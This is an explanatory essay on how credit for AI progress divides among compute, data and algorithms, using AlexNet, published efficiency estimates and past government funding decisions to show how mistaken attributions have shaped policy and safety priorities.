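# How Misjudging the Sources of AI Progress Has Misled Policy and Safety Priorities

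## Compute, data and algorithms as sources of AI progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved because developers have used more computing power, trained on more or better data, and found better methods. All three changed at once in most of the advances of the past fifteen years, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Governments still have to choose which research to fund, which computer chips to keep from rivals and which AI models to regulate. Philanthropists and safety researchers choose what to prepare for and by when, and companies write rules about when to slow down. Each of these choices rests partly on an attribution, meaning a claim about which factor caused a given piece of progress, and some of these attributions have been wrong.

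Computer scientists have long divided the subject this way. Ben Buchanan, who later advised the White House on AI, brought the division to policymakers as the "AI triad" in a paper for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In Buchanan's summary, machine learning systems "use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data". The paper's example is GPT-3, a text generator from OpenAI. OpenAI's engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them, built a system with about 175 billion adjustable numbers, and ran it on high-performance computers for days. More than 100 experts name the same three inputs in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

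### The basic terms

Those adjustable numbers are a model's parameters, and training is the process of setting them. The training software feeds the model examples, measures its error, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce that error. In a neural network, the kind of model behind nearly all current AI, most parameters are the strengths of connections between simple units stacked in layers. Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for the US Congress, gives the example of "unbelievable" being split into "un", "believe" and "able".

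Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. It is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals, such as a multiplication. Chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second, but the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. Training compute is all the compute a developer uses to produce a model. Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time it answers or reasons.

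Training has stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest, the model learns to predict text or other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at the same time. Later stages refine the model, for example through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and the training software adjusts it towards what earns reward. For most of the past decade, the big gains came from larger training runs. Since the start of 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more of them have come from the later stages and from inference compute. A claim that more compute caused an advance can therefore now refer either to larger training runs or to more compute used in later stages and inference.

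Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that let a model reach the same performance with less training compute. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-5 beat its earlier GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. Researchers measure such gains by how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one, which they call the compute-equivalent gain. Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by this gain. If a new method needs a quarter of the compute, a 10²⁴ FLOP training run that uses it has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

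The label "algorithmic" is imprecise, though. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, points out that cleaner or better-chosen training data also reduces the compute a model needs, so much of the progress credited to algorithms may come from data. The estimates of the yearly gain that *The Closing Window* (2026) collects also vary widely, from 3 times to 60 times.

### Counting training compute

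For most language models a rule of thumb gives the training compute from two numbers. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters spends about 2N FLOP. To learn from that token, the training software then works backwards through the layers to find how each parameter affected the error, and this costs about twice as much again, or 4N. That makes 6N per token. Over D training tokens:

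training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Multiplying a model's parameters by its training tokens, and then by six, gives an estimate of its training compute in FLOP. This rule goes back at least to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The European Commission's guidance on AI regulation includes a small model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. For that model, the rule gives 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the Commission's own figure as it appears in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The rule also holds up well at large scale. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) applied it to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed count.

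The formula also reveals a problem with the triad, because D, the quantity of data, is one of the terms used to calculate compute. A developer who trains the same model on twice as many tokens doubles both data and compute, so any improvement can correctly be attributed to either. EU regulators accept this overlap; the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes compute as a combined measure of model size and dataset size. Model size is also classified inconsistently. Buchanan counts GPT-3's 175 billion parameters as part of the algorithm, while Kaplan and colleagues treat the number of parameters as a matter of scale, alongside data and compute.

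### AlexNet

AlexNet, a neural network that recognised photographs, is the standard example of compute, data and algorithms arriving together. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, and their adviser Geoffrey Hinton entered it in the 2012 ImageNet contest, where programs sort pictures into 1,000 categories. The right label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, as Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) reported in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Almost none of the leading papers on computer vision used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all of them did afterwards, the historian Hansen Hsu (2025) writes in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*.

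None of AlexNet's ingredients was brand new. It was a convolutional network, a design that slides the same small pattern detectors across an image, and Yann LeCun had shown in the late 1980s that such networks could learn to read handwritten digits. The pictures came from ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li's group completed in 2009 by paying online workers to label images from the web. ImageNet held over 15 million pictures, and the contest used about 1.2 million of them for training. The computing power came from graphics chips developed for video games. In 2007, the chip designer Nvidia had released CUDA, software that let programmers use its graphics chips for other work. Krizhevsky trained the network on two Nvidia cards in a bedroom at his parents' house, and one training run took five to six days.

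Which one did it? There is a decent case for each.

The best evidence for the importance of data comes from an earlier, similar network. In 2011 Dan Cireşan and others at Jürgen Schmidhuber's lab in Switzerland already had a convolutional network running on GPUs. It won four image recognition contests, but the contests used smaller datasets and the field took little notice. Krizhevsky and colleagues also lean towards data as the explanation in an epilogue they added when their paper was reprinted in 2017, where they call ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient".

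ImageNet had been open to everyone since the first contest in 2010, but other methods made only marginal gains over the next two years. On the 2010 test pictures, the winning entry had an error rate of 28.2%, and the best result published between then and AlexNet was 25.7%. AlexNet's error rate was 17.0%. Its rivals had the same pictures and could have bought the same graphics cards, so its advantage over them came from its method.

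Researchers in the 1980s had networks with several layers and a workable way to train them, but the deep ones disappointed. In a prologue to the same reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues blame a shortage of labelled data and computation. Even in 2012, GPU memory and the training time they would accept were the main limits on the size of their network, and they expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

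All three arguments are sound, and they don't conflict, because each compares AlexNet with a different predecessor. AlexNet beat the runner-up by about 11 percentage points. If that lead needed all three factors, removing any one would eliminate nearly all of it. By that test, data, compute and method would each get credit for about 11 points, for a total of 33 points of credit for an 11-point gain. Adding the factors one at a time doesn't solve the problem, because the last one added gets all the credit, and the order is an accident of history. If Li had finished ImageNet in 1995, people would probably now describe the graphics chip as the missing ingredient. As Hsu puts it, "Each of these needed the other." Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* credits three people whom others had doubted: Hinton for the networks, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen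 Huang for the chips, and Li for the data.

The narrower question of what is holding back a particular developer at a given time does have an answer, but it changes with the place and the year. For the Swiss lab in 2011 it was probably data, and for the other entrants in the contest it was method. Kaplan and colleagues later found a similar pattern in language models, where enlarging the model or the dataset kept helping only as long as the other was not the bottleneck. On their 2020 figures, a model eight times larger needed roughly five times the data to avoid a performance penalty.

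Inside AlexNet the factors also stood in for one another to some extent:

- A simpler formula for each unit's output let a small test network reach a set error rate six times faster than the usual formula did. That is a change of method with the same effect as faster chips.
- Cropping and mirroring the pictures multiplied the training set by 2,048, at almost no cost in computing time. Here a method stood in for data, though only partly, since the new pictures were close copies of the old ones.
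- A technique called dropout, which switches off half the units in some layers at random during training, kept the network from memorising its examples. It also roughly doubled the number of training steps, so the team was paying in compute for a shortage of data.

The headline error rate of 15.3% also depended on more than the algorithm. It came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full 15 million pictures. A single network trained on the contest pictures alone had an error rate of 18.2%, so about 3 of the 11 percentage points of improvement came from using more compute and data with much the same method.

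### How attributions go wrong

The most obvious mistake is to credit or blame the wrong factor. When deep networks gave disappointing results in the 1980s, many researchers blamed the method, concluding that training networks from a random starting point was too difficult. With hindsight, Krizhevsky and colleagues instead blamed a shortage of data and compute. Their explanation is a little too simple, because the method also needed some improvement. By their own account, they could not have experimented with networks as large as AlexNet using the older formula for a unit's output.

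People can also pick the right factor and measure it badly. Someone in 2012 might have correctly believed that compute mattered but estimated it from the number of parameters. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and saw 1.2 million images about 90 times each, so the 6ND rule, with images in place of tokens, gives about 3.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. This estimate is far too low because, as Erben and colleagues note, convolutional networks reuse the same parameters across an image. The layer sizes in the AlexNet paper imply some 720 million multiply-and-add steps per image, twelve times the number of parameters, and a true total near 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The convolutional layers hold less than 5% of the parameters but do about nine-tenths of the arithmetic. A newer version of this mistake is to count only pretraining compute when a model owes much of its ability to the compute it uses while answering.

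Another error is to extend a trend beyond the range where anyone measured it. Epoch AI discusses one study of algorithmic progress whose experiments used 10¹⁸ FLOP or less, but whose conclusions covered models at 10²³ FLOP. Those conclusions may be right, but the experiments can't confirm them, because the benefit of a new method can grow or shrink with scale.

Lastly, people treat complementary inputs as substitutes. An organisation short of one input will be tempted to make up for it with another. Small substitutions do work, as when AlexNet's training used mirrored and cropped copies of ImageNet pictures, but large ones may not. Nobody could have produced ImageNet by mirroring and cropping the much smaller collections that came before it.

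A mistaken belief about the sources of AI progress can be blamed for a bad outcome only if three conditions hold. The belief must be wrong on the best evidence now available. The people who acted on it must have been likely to decide differently without it. And the outcome must have resulted from the error rather than from poor execution or chance.

The computer vision field's long resistance to neural networks was a mistake that affected decisions, but it is harder to determine how much it delayed progress. Most vision researchers thought that a system had to be designed by hand, with a detailed understanding of the task, until AlexNet and its successors proved them wrong. According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, who were not neutral, reviewers for the leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators at about the time of AlexNet because it used neural networks and so offered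 no insight into how to design a vision system. Had the whole field backed neural networks from 1990, it would still have lacked CUDA until 2007 and ImageNet until 2009, which suggests that the mistake delayed progress by a few years rather than twenty. The delay may have been longer, however, if a field that believed in learning from examples would have collected them sooner. Li started on ImageNet in 2006, against the conventional wisdom of the time, and labelling photographs from the web did not require better chips.

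## Why credit for AI progress is hard to divide

Training compute is measured in FLOP, but better methods have no natural unit, so researchers measure them by their compute-equivalent gain. Central estimates of that gain range from about 1.6x to 20x per year. Some of that spread comes from limited data, and some comes from choices about what to hold fixed, which more data would not settle.

### A fixed target

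The simplest approach is to pick a level of performance and track the compute needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI used AlexNet's accuracy in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They retrained a series of later image networks from public code and recorded when each one matched AlexNet. EfficientNet, a 2019 design, needed 44 times less compute, a halving about every 16 months. Forecasters of advanced AI later used this figure. Over the same seven years, chips that doubled in performance every two years, in line with Moore's law, would have cut the cost 11-fold.

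Most of the gain came from faster learning. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures than AlexNet, and half as much arithmetic per pass. But the combined 44-fold gain depended on how the networks were trained. AlexNet trained for 90 passes but had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62. If its training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Using a smoother schedule to lower the newer networks' learning rates often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four.

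The choice of performance target can matter even more. Hernandez and Brown warn that their figure of 44 may be far too low, because AlexNet's accuracy was new in 2012 and their method only counts progress after that. Nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimate that the compute needed to label 60% of ImageNet pictures correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved about every three weeks. If the target is hard enough, older methods may never reach it with any amount of compute, and algorithms then get all the credit.

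### Averaging over every order

Erdil and Besiroglu also tried to divide the credit among all three factors, by fitting a formula to more than a hundred published image models. In the formula, accuracy is the product of two S-shaped curves, one rising with compute and the other with the number of training pictures, so a shortage of either holds accuracy down. Both curves also shift with the calendar year. They attribute that shift to algorithms, though it would also include the effect of anything else that improved over time, such as better-chosen pictures.

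A formula like this can predict the accuracy of models that nobody built, such as one with 2012 methods and 2020 compute. The credit each factor gets can depend on the order in which the factors are added, so Erdil and Besiroglu use Shapley values, a method from game theory. They add the three factors in each of the six possible orders and average the contribution each factor makes when it is added.

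In the AlexNet example, the factor added last gets all the credit for the 11-point lead. Each of the three factors comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets an average of 3.7 points, and the shares now add up to 11.

For real pairs of models, the shares vary a lot:

| Earlier model | Later model | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | no increase |
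| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Algorithms mattered more in the early years and compute more in the later ones. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the two were about equally important overall. They estimate that better methods halved the compute requirement every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

A Shapley share splits a total fairly among factors, but it does not predict what would happen if one factor were missing. In the AlexNet example, compute gets a third of the credit, yet nearly the whole lead would disappear without it. Someone deciding whether to restrict compute needs to know how much would be lost without it, but published estimates usually report something closer to a Shapley share.

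### The 22,000-fold estimate for language models

The best-known estimate for language models is much larger. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of published models in 2024 and estimated that better methods had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their central estimate is that efficiency rose about threefold a year. After a later update to the data, the 95% confidence interval for that yearly rate was 1.5 to 64 times.

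They assumed in their statistical analysis that methods improved at a steady exponential rate and that every lab had equally good methods at any given time. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, now calls the second assumption clearly false. If the labs with the most compute also have the best methods, the analysis can attribute the effect of one to the other. The researcher Parker Whitfill has made a critique along these lines, which Ho calls potentially devastating because it implies that the true rate of improvement could be up to nine times slower.

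A later attempt used better measures of ability but was similarly uncertain. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 tests into a single scale of capability. To isolate the effect of compute, they compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, where methods and data stayed the same but compute varied. They then credited the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods. Their central estimate was a sixfold gain a year, but results ranged from no gain to 50-fold, largely depending on which generation of Llama they used. They also lacked the data to test whether a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and huge training runs, so they assumed that it does.

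### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, while trying to account for the 22,000-fold gain invention by invention. They started with ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much worse it does. They used a model with only 3.6 million parameters, built as a transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, retrained the model, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss, its error at predicting text.

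Most of the components made little difference. The largest gain, 1.87 times, came from moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. A better rule for adjusting the parameters gave a gain of 1.67 times, a newer way of encoding word order 1.44 times, and a newer formula for each unit's output 1.17 times. The schedule for lowering the learning rate made less than 5% difference.

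Multiplying these gains by the gain from adopting the transformer gives 21.7, but the measured gain of the complete modern transformer over its predecessor was only 7.9. Parts designed to work together look more valuable when removed one by one, so multiplying the results of separate ablations overstates the total gain. Gundlach and colleagues compare such ablations to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T.

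They then included rough figures from other research: 3 times for better training data, 2 times for mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of the network for each token, and 1.6 times for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The combined gain was about 76 times, or 1/290 of the 22,000.

To look for the rest, they trained a range of model sizes using both the transformer and the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the older design, which processes text one token after another. For each design they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from, in this case, its training compute. With C for compute, the fits were:

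LSTM: loss − 1.9 ∝ C^(−0.067)

transformer: loss − 1.9 ∝ C^(−0.093)

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The larger exponent means that the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore a function of compute, f(C): a transformer trained with C/f(C) FLOP matches an LSTM trained with C FLOP. Setting the two losses equal and solving gives

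f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

so the transformer's advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The transformer is thus a scale-dependent improvement, one whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. The smaller changes since 2017 are not. A transformer with four of its components put back to older versions had almost the same exponent as the modern one, 0.089.

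Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that scale the move from the LSTM to the early transformer is worth 352 times. A better balance between model size and training data, the shift from the Kaplan to the Chinchilla scaling law, is worth another 3.7 times. Everything else they counted adds 2.6 times, and the total is about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, their shares have to be worked out on a log scale:

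log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 0.88

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the gain, and the transformer alone for 72%. The remaining gap to 22,000 is a factor of 6.5. On this account, most of the progress that seemed to come from a stream of new methods came from the transformer, invented in 2017, and a correction to how developers used it, with benefits that grew as training runs got larger.

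The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The LSTM curve is extrapolated about five orders of magnitude past the last measurement. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be 485 or 35,860 instead of 3,360, even with the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap.

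Other evidence suggests that the transformer's advantage was already large in 2017. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) uses compute figures from the original transformer paper to estimate a gain of 20 to 50 times on translation, and Hernandez and Brown found 61 times on a similar comparison. Sanderson and colleagues also trained small models, in which the methods they expected to help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 times. The methods they expected to need scale made the smallest models worse, but caught up with the baseline as the models grew.

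Scale dependence makes it hard to say what the rate of progress is. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but with no new ideas. Their algorithmic efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because they are twice as efficient as those at both the start and the end. Both figures are correct, so rapid progress measured against an old baseline doesn't guarantee that anyone is improving on today's methods.

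### Compute at the frontier and below it

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied finished models instead of running experiments. They collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They divided the differences in score among compute, progress shared by the whole field, the advantages of particular developers, and factors specific to each model.

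For the best models, compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance. Its share was 77% for Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first year, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model at the end of the period. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. That increase alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose, because GPT-4.5 did worse than a typical OpenAI model would have done with the same compute.

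Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation, and nearly half is specific to individual models. Progress in methods shows up most clearly in small models. Over the period, the compute needed to score 15%, after correcting for lucky guesses, fell 50-fold among the major developers and almost 8,000-fold with smaller developers included.

The frontier result has two weaknesses. It relies on outside estimates of the compute used for GPT-4.5 and other proprietary models, although compute remained the main factor when Mertens and colleagues left those models out. It also excludes reasoning models, which use extra inference compute to work through a problem before answering. With ten of these added, frontier progress appeared to depend less on training compute, and reasoning models have led the field since.

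The phrase "explained by compute" is also ambiguous when nearly all of the models are transformers. On Gundlach's exponents, an LSTM would need well over 100,000 times more compute to cut its reducible loss by as much as a transformer does with 5,000 times more. The regression attributes all of that improvement to compute, whereas a comparison with 2012 methods would attribute much of it to the transformer. The two studies can therefore both be right. They are not fully independent, though, because Neil Thompson of MIT is an author of both and of the 22,000-fold estimate.

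### How much of it is better data

Most of these estimates credit algorithms with whatever progress is left after accounting for compute and sometimes the amount of data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), machine learning researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of this remainder comes from better data. Millidge compares Llama 2, from 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, which is far better despite having nearly the same design and training method. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data was larger and included a great deal of synthetic text, written by other models, on mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge also cites the revenue of two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, which each took in around $1 billion, mostly from AI labs.

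Millidge acknowledges that this is an insider's judgement more than a measurement, but also proposes a test, which is to train old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute and see where the gains come from. Patel and Han ran a version of this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. Switching to the newer data improved results as much as using 12 times more compute, and switching to the newer recipes improved them as much as using 3.7 times more.

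Even in this clean experiment, the division of credit depends on which change is counted first. The separate gains of 12-fold from better data and 3.7-fold from the new recipe multiply to 44, but Patel and Han put the joint gain at 1.57 times a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. If those figures are comparable, better data gives a 12-fold gain when added to the old recipe but only about a fourfold gain when added to the new one. On a log scale, data then deserves 92% of the credit if it is counted first and 52% if it is counted second. Averaging the two orders, as Shapley values do, gives it about 72%.

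So for small models on easy tests, Millidge looks right. There are good reasons to expect data's share to be smaller at the frontier. Patel and Han suggest that small models gain a lot from clean data because they have little room to store anything else, whereas large models can absorb low-quality text along with the useful text. They also think the main value of newer recipes is that they keep very large training runs from breaking down, which an experiment with small runs cannot detect. Gundlach and colleagues cite larger runs, of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. The results also depend on the choice of test. The Pile, a collection that includes legal opinions, patents and computer code, did worse than the simpler web dataset before it, probably because the tests hardly covered those subjects.

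However, Patel and Han mostly compared different ways of filtering the same web pages. They left out synthetic data and material written by paid experts, which are central to Millidge's argument. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same dataset, so their experiments could not have detected a gain from better data. Ho also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale dependence does.

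Some of the gain credited to data comes from uncounted compute. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it learned from, with about 3% of the training compute. Studies normally count only the smaller model's compute, so the saving looks like better software, even though training the larger model also took compute.

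### What a limit on compute would do

Suppose a government holds a developer to a tenth of the compute that its rivals use. If better methods help equally at every scale and spread freely, the developer will reach today's leading performance once those methods have become ten times more efficient. The wait depends on the yearly rate:

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Years to make up a tenfold shortage |
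|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.6× | 5.1 |
| Hernandez and Brown | image models at AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× | 4.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | language models, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1× | 3.1 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | image models since 2012 | 2.5× | 2.5 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | language models, 2012–2023 | 3× | 2.1 |
| Mertens and colleagues | shared progress, early 2023 to late 2024 | about 3.5× | 1.8 |
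| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | leading language models on 38 tests | 6× | 1.3 |

On this reading, a developer whose compute is limited reaches any given level of ability one to five years later than it otherwise would. Its rivals would also keep improving, so it could stay behind them throughout.

If the large gains depend on scale, a limit on compute also reduces the benefit a developer gets from better methods. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the algorithmic progress since 2012 may have improved efficiency only about 20 times, less than the 32 times that ten years of Moore's law would give. This extra loss is easy to overstate for a developer that already trains large transformers. If it has a tenth of its rivals' compute, it is behind by a factor of ten, and the gap looks bigger only when each side's compute is converted into the amount an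 LSTM would need for the same performance. The limit would do more harm if the next major invention also needed scale, because the developer would benefit less from it and might never discover it, since it could look useless in small tests.

The findings of Mertens and colleagues imply that a limit on compute would work well at the frontier and poorly below it. Developers short of compute would struggle to build the best model, but matching an older one would keep getting cheaper. Whether that is good enough depends on what the policy is meant to prevent. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose spending on compute grows exponentially with one whose spending stays flat. As long as both benefit from better chips and methods, the gap between their models eventually closes on any measure with a ceiling, such as the share of exam questions answered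 correctly, but it never closes on many open-ended measures, such as the length of task a model can complete.

A limit on compute therefore only delays a danger that arises once a model passes a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through key steps towards a biological weapon. It could preserve a lasting advantage when the danger keeps growing with ability, as with the number of targets an attacker can hit. Fogelson and colleagues find that scale-dependent methods do not change this long-run result. Methods that leading companies keep secret would slow others from catching up, but would not stop them unless shared progress ended altogether.

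If most AI progress comes from data, a limit on chips leaves much of it unrestricted. A developer with few chips can download a well-filtered public dataset or pay experts to write examples. It can also train on a stronger model's answers, and so benefit from compute that the limit was supposed to deny it. Restricting these methods would mean controlling access to datasets and to the outputs of leading models. A limit on chips would still have some effect, because generating synthetic data and training on it both take compute.

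## Government bets on logic, expert knowledge and special machines, 1966 to 1997

Governments acted on beliefs about the sources of AI progress long before anyone tried to measure those sources. Between 1966 and 1997, public funders in the United States, Britain and Japan cut some lines of research and spent heavily on others, partly because of what they thought made programs work, which was usually logic and human expertise. Most experts expected faster computers to help only once the programs' reasoning was right.

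### Machine translation and ALPAC

By 1964 the US Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had funded research on machine translation for about ten years. They asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and it set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. In 1966 the committee concluded that useful machine translation of general scientific text did not exist and was not imminent.

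Most of its reasoning was about demand. The government mainly wanted Russian documents in English, and it had plenty of people to translate them. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, notes that one agency had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The Air Force's machine system took 109 days to deliver a document, largely because people had to correct the output, while outside contractors took at least 65. Uncorrected output took about twice as long to read, so human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. These arguments don't depend on why the machine translations were bad.

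The committee thought the reason was that researchers understood language too poorly and that small demonstrations had misled them. In 1954, IBM and Georgetown University had demonstrated a system that translated a few carefully chosen sentences quite readably. Ten years later, bigger systems did worse on real scientific papers. In a statement printed at the front of the National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966), Pierce warned that work with miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive", and that the real problems appeared only when the grammar, dictionary and text collection exceeded a certain size. He asked for $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics at four or five centres.

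US government funding for machine translation mostly stopped for some twenty years. The break was less abrupt than is often thought, since Georgetown had lost its funding in 1963 and the University of Texas kept going until 1975. The committee's figure of $20 million spent on the field is probably too high. Hutchins puts the total nearer $12–13 million, because much of the military money seems to have gone to computer equipment.

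Pierce was right about scale but only half right about the remedy. The statistical systems that later overtook hand-written rules learned from large collections of existing translations, with much less linguistic theory than the committee expected. That error probably did little harm. Cost alone would have led the committee to advise against funding practical systems, and computers in 1966 could not have handled enough text for the statistical approach to work.

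### Perceptrons and the retreat from neural networks

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, introduced the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to classify patterns. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT made the mathematical case against neural networks in *Perceptrons* (1969), proving that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections could not do certain simple tasks.

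One of these tasks is parity, which means telling whether an odd number of inputs are on. In the smallest case there are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the unit should switch on when exactly one of them is 1. The unit multiplies the inputs by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold θ. It therefore needs

w₁ > θ, w₂ > θ, w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ and 0 ≤ θ

The first two conditions give w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, which contradicts the third condition. No weights meet all the conditions, so more training or compute can't help. A second layer solves the problem, because one unit can detect "at least one input", another can detect "both", and a third can combine their outputs. But in 1969 researchers had no good general way to train the extra layer.

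Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, shows that people read more into this result than had been proved. The proofs covered only single-layer networks, and Minsky and Papert's view that deeper ones would disappoint was an intuitive judgement. H. D. Block, who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that the potential of perceptrons was "still mostly unexplored", but other researchers applied the book's conclusions to all neural networks. Minsky later said that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book, which "put a stop to those".

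The timing makes it hard to blame the book for the whole decline. Neural-network research was already in crisis in the mid-1960s, when its rival, symbolic AI, which manipulates words and other symbols by explicit rules, was becoming established. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (later DARPA), backed the leading symbolic laboratories, at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University. According to Olazaran, the laboratories also monopolised access to computers, while several early neural networks were special-purpose analogue machines, a technology that was losing out to digital. Olazaran belongs to a school of sociology that explains scientific victories by the allies each side recruits, and so may give the networks' technical failures too little weight. Still, the mathematics clearly shows a gap between what Minsky and Papert proved and what the field concluded.

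### The Lighthill report

In Britain the doubts extended to symbolic AI. The Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, commissioned a review from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who specialised in fluid dynamics and had no background in AI. The council published the review with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill's general explanation for the field's disappointments was that researchers had failed to recognise the "combinatorial explosion".

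In chess, for example, a typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking d moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, means examining about 35^d positions. A computer ten times faster can look only log 10 / log 35 ≈ 0.65 of a move further. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice, cuts the total to about 35^(d/2) at best, in which case the tenfold speed-up adds 1.3 moves. Lighthill wrote that in automated theorem proving, the combinatorial explosion was rapidly cancelling any advantage from faster computers.

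Lighthill thought programs did well only when their developers had built in a great deal of knowledge about the task. In chess, people supplied the evaluation function, a formula for judging whether a position is good, and the computer added only speed and reliability. Lighthill also praised DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, because its developers had studied the chemistry so carefully. He thought general-purpose intelligence was still as remote as ever.

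Funding for basic AI research in Britain soon dried up (Bushell, 2025, *Brain boxes*). Howe's *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* dates the recovery to the government's Alvey programme of 1983.

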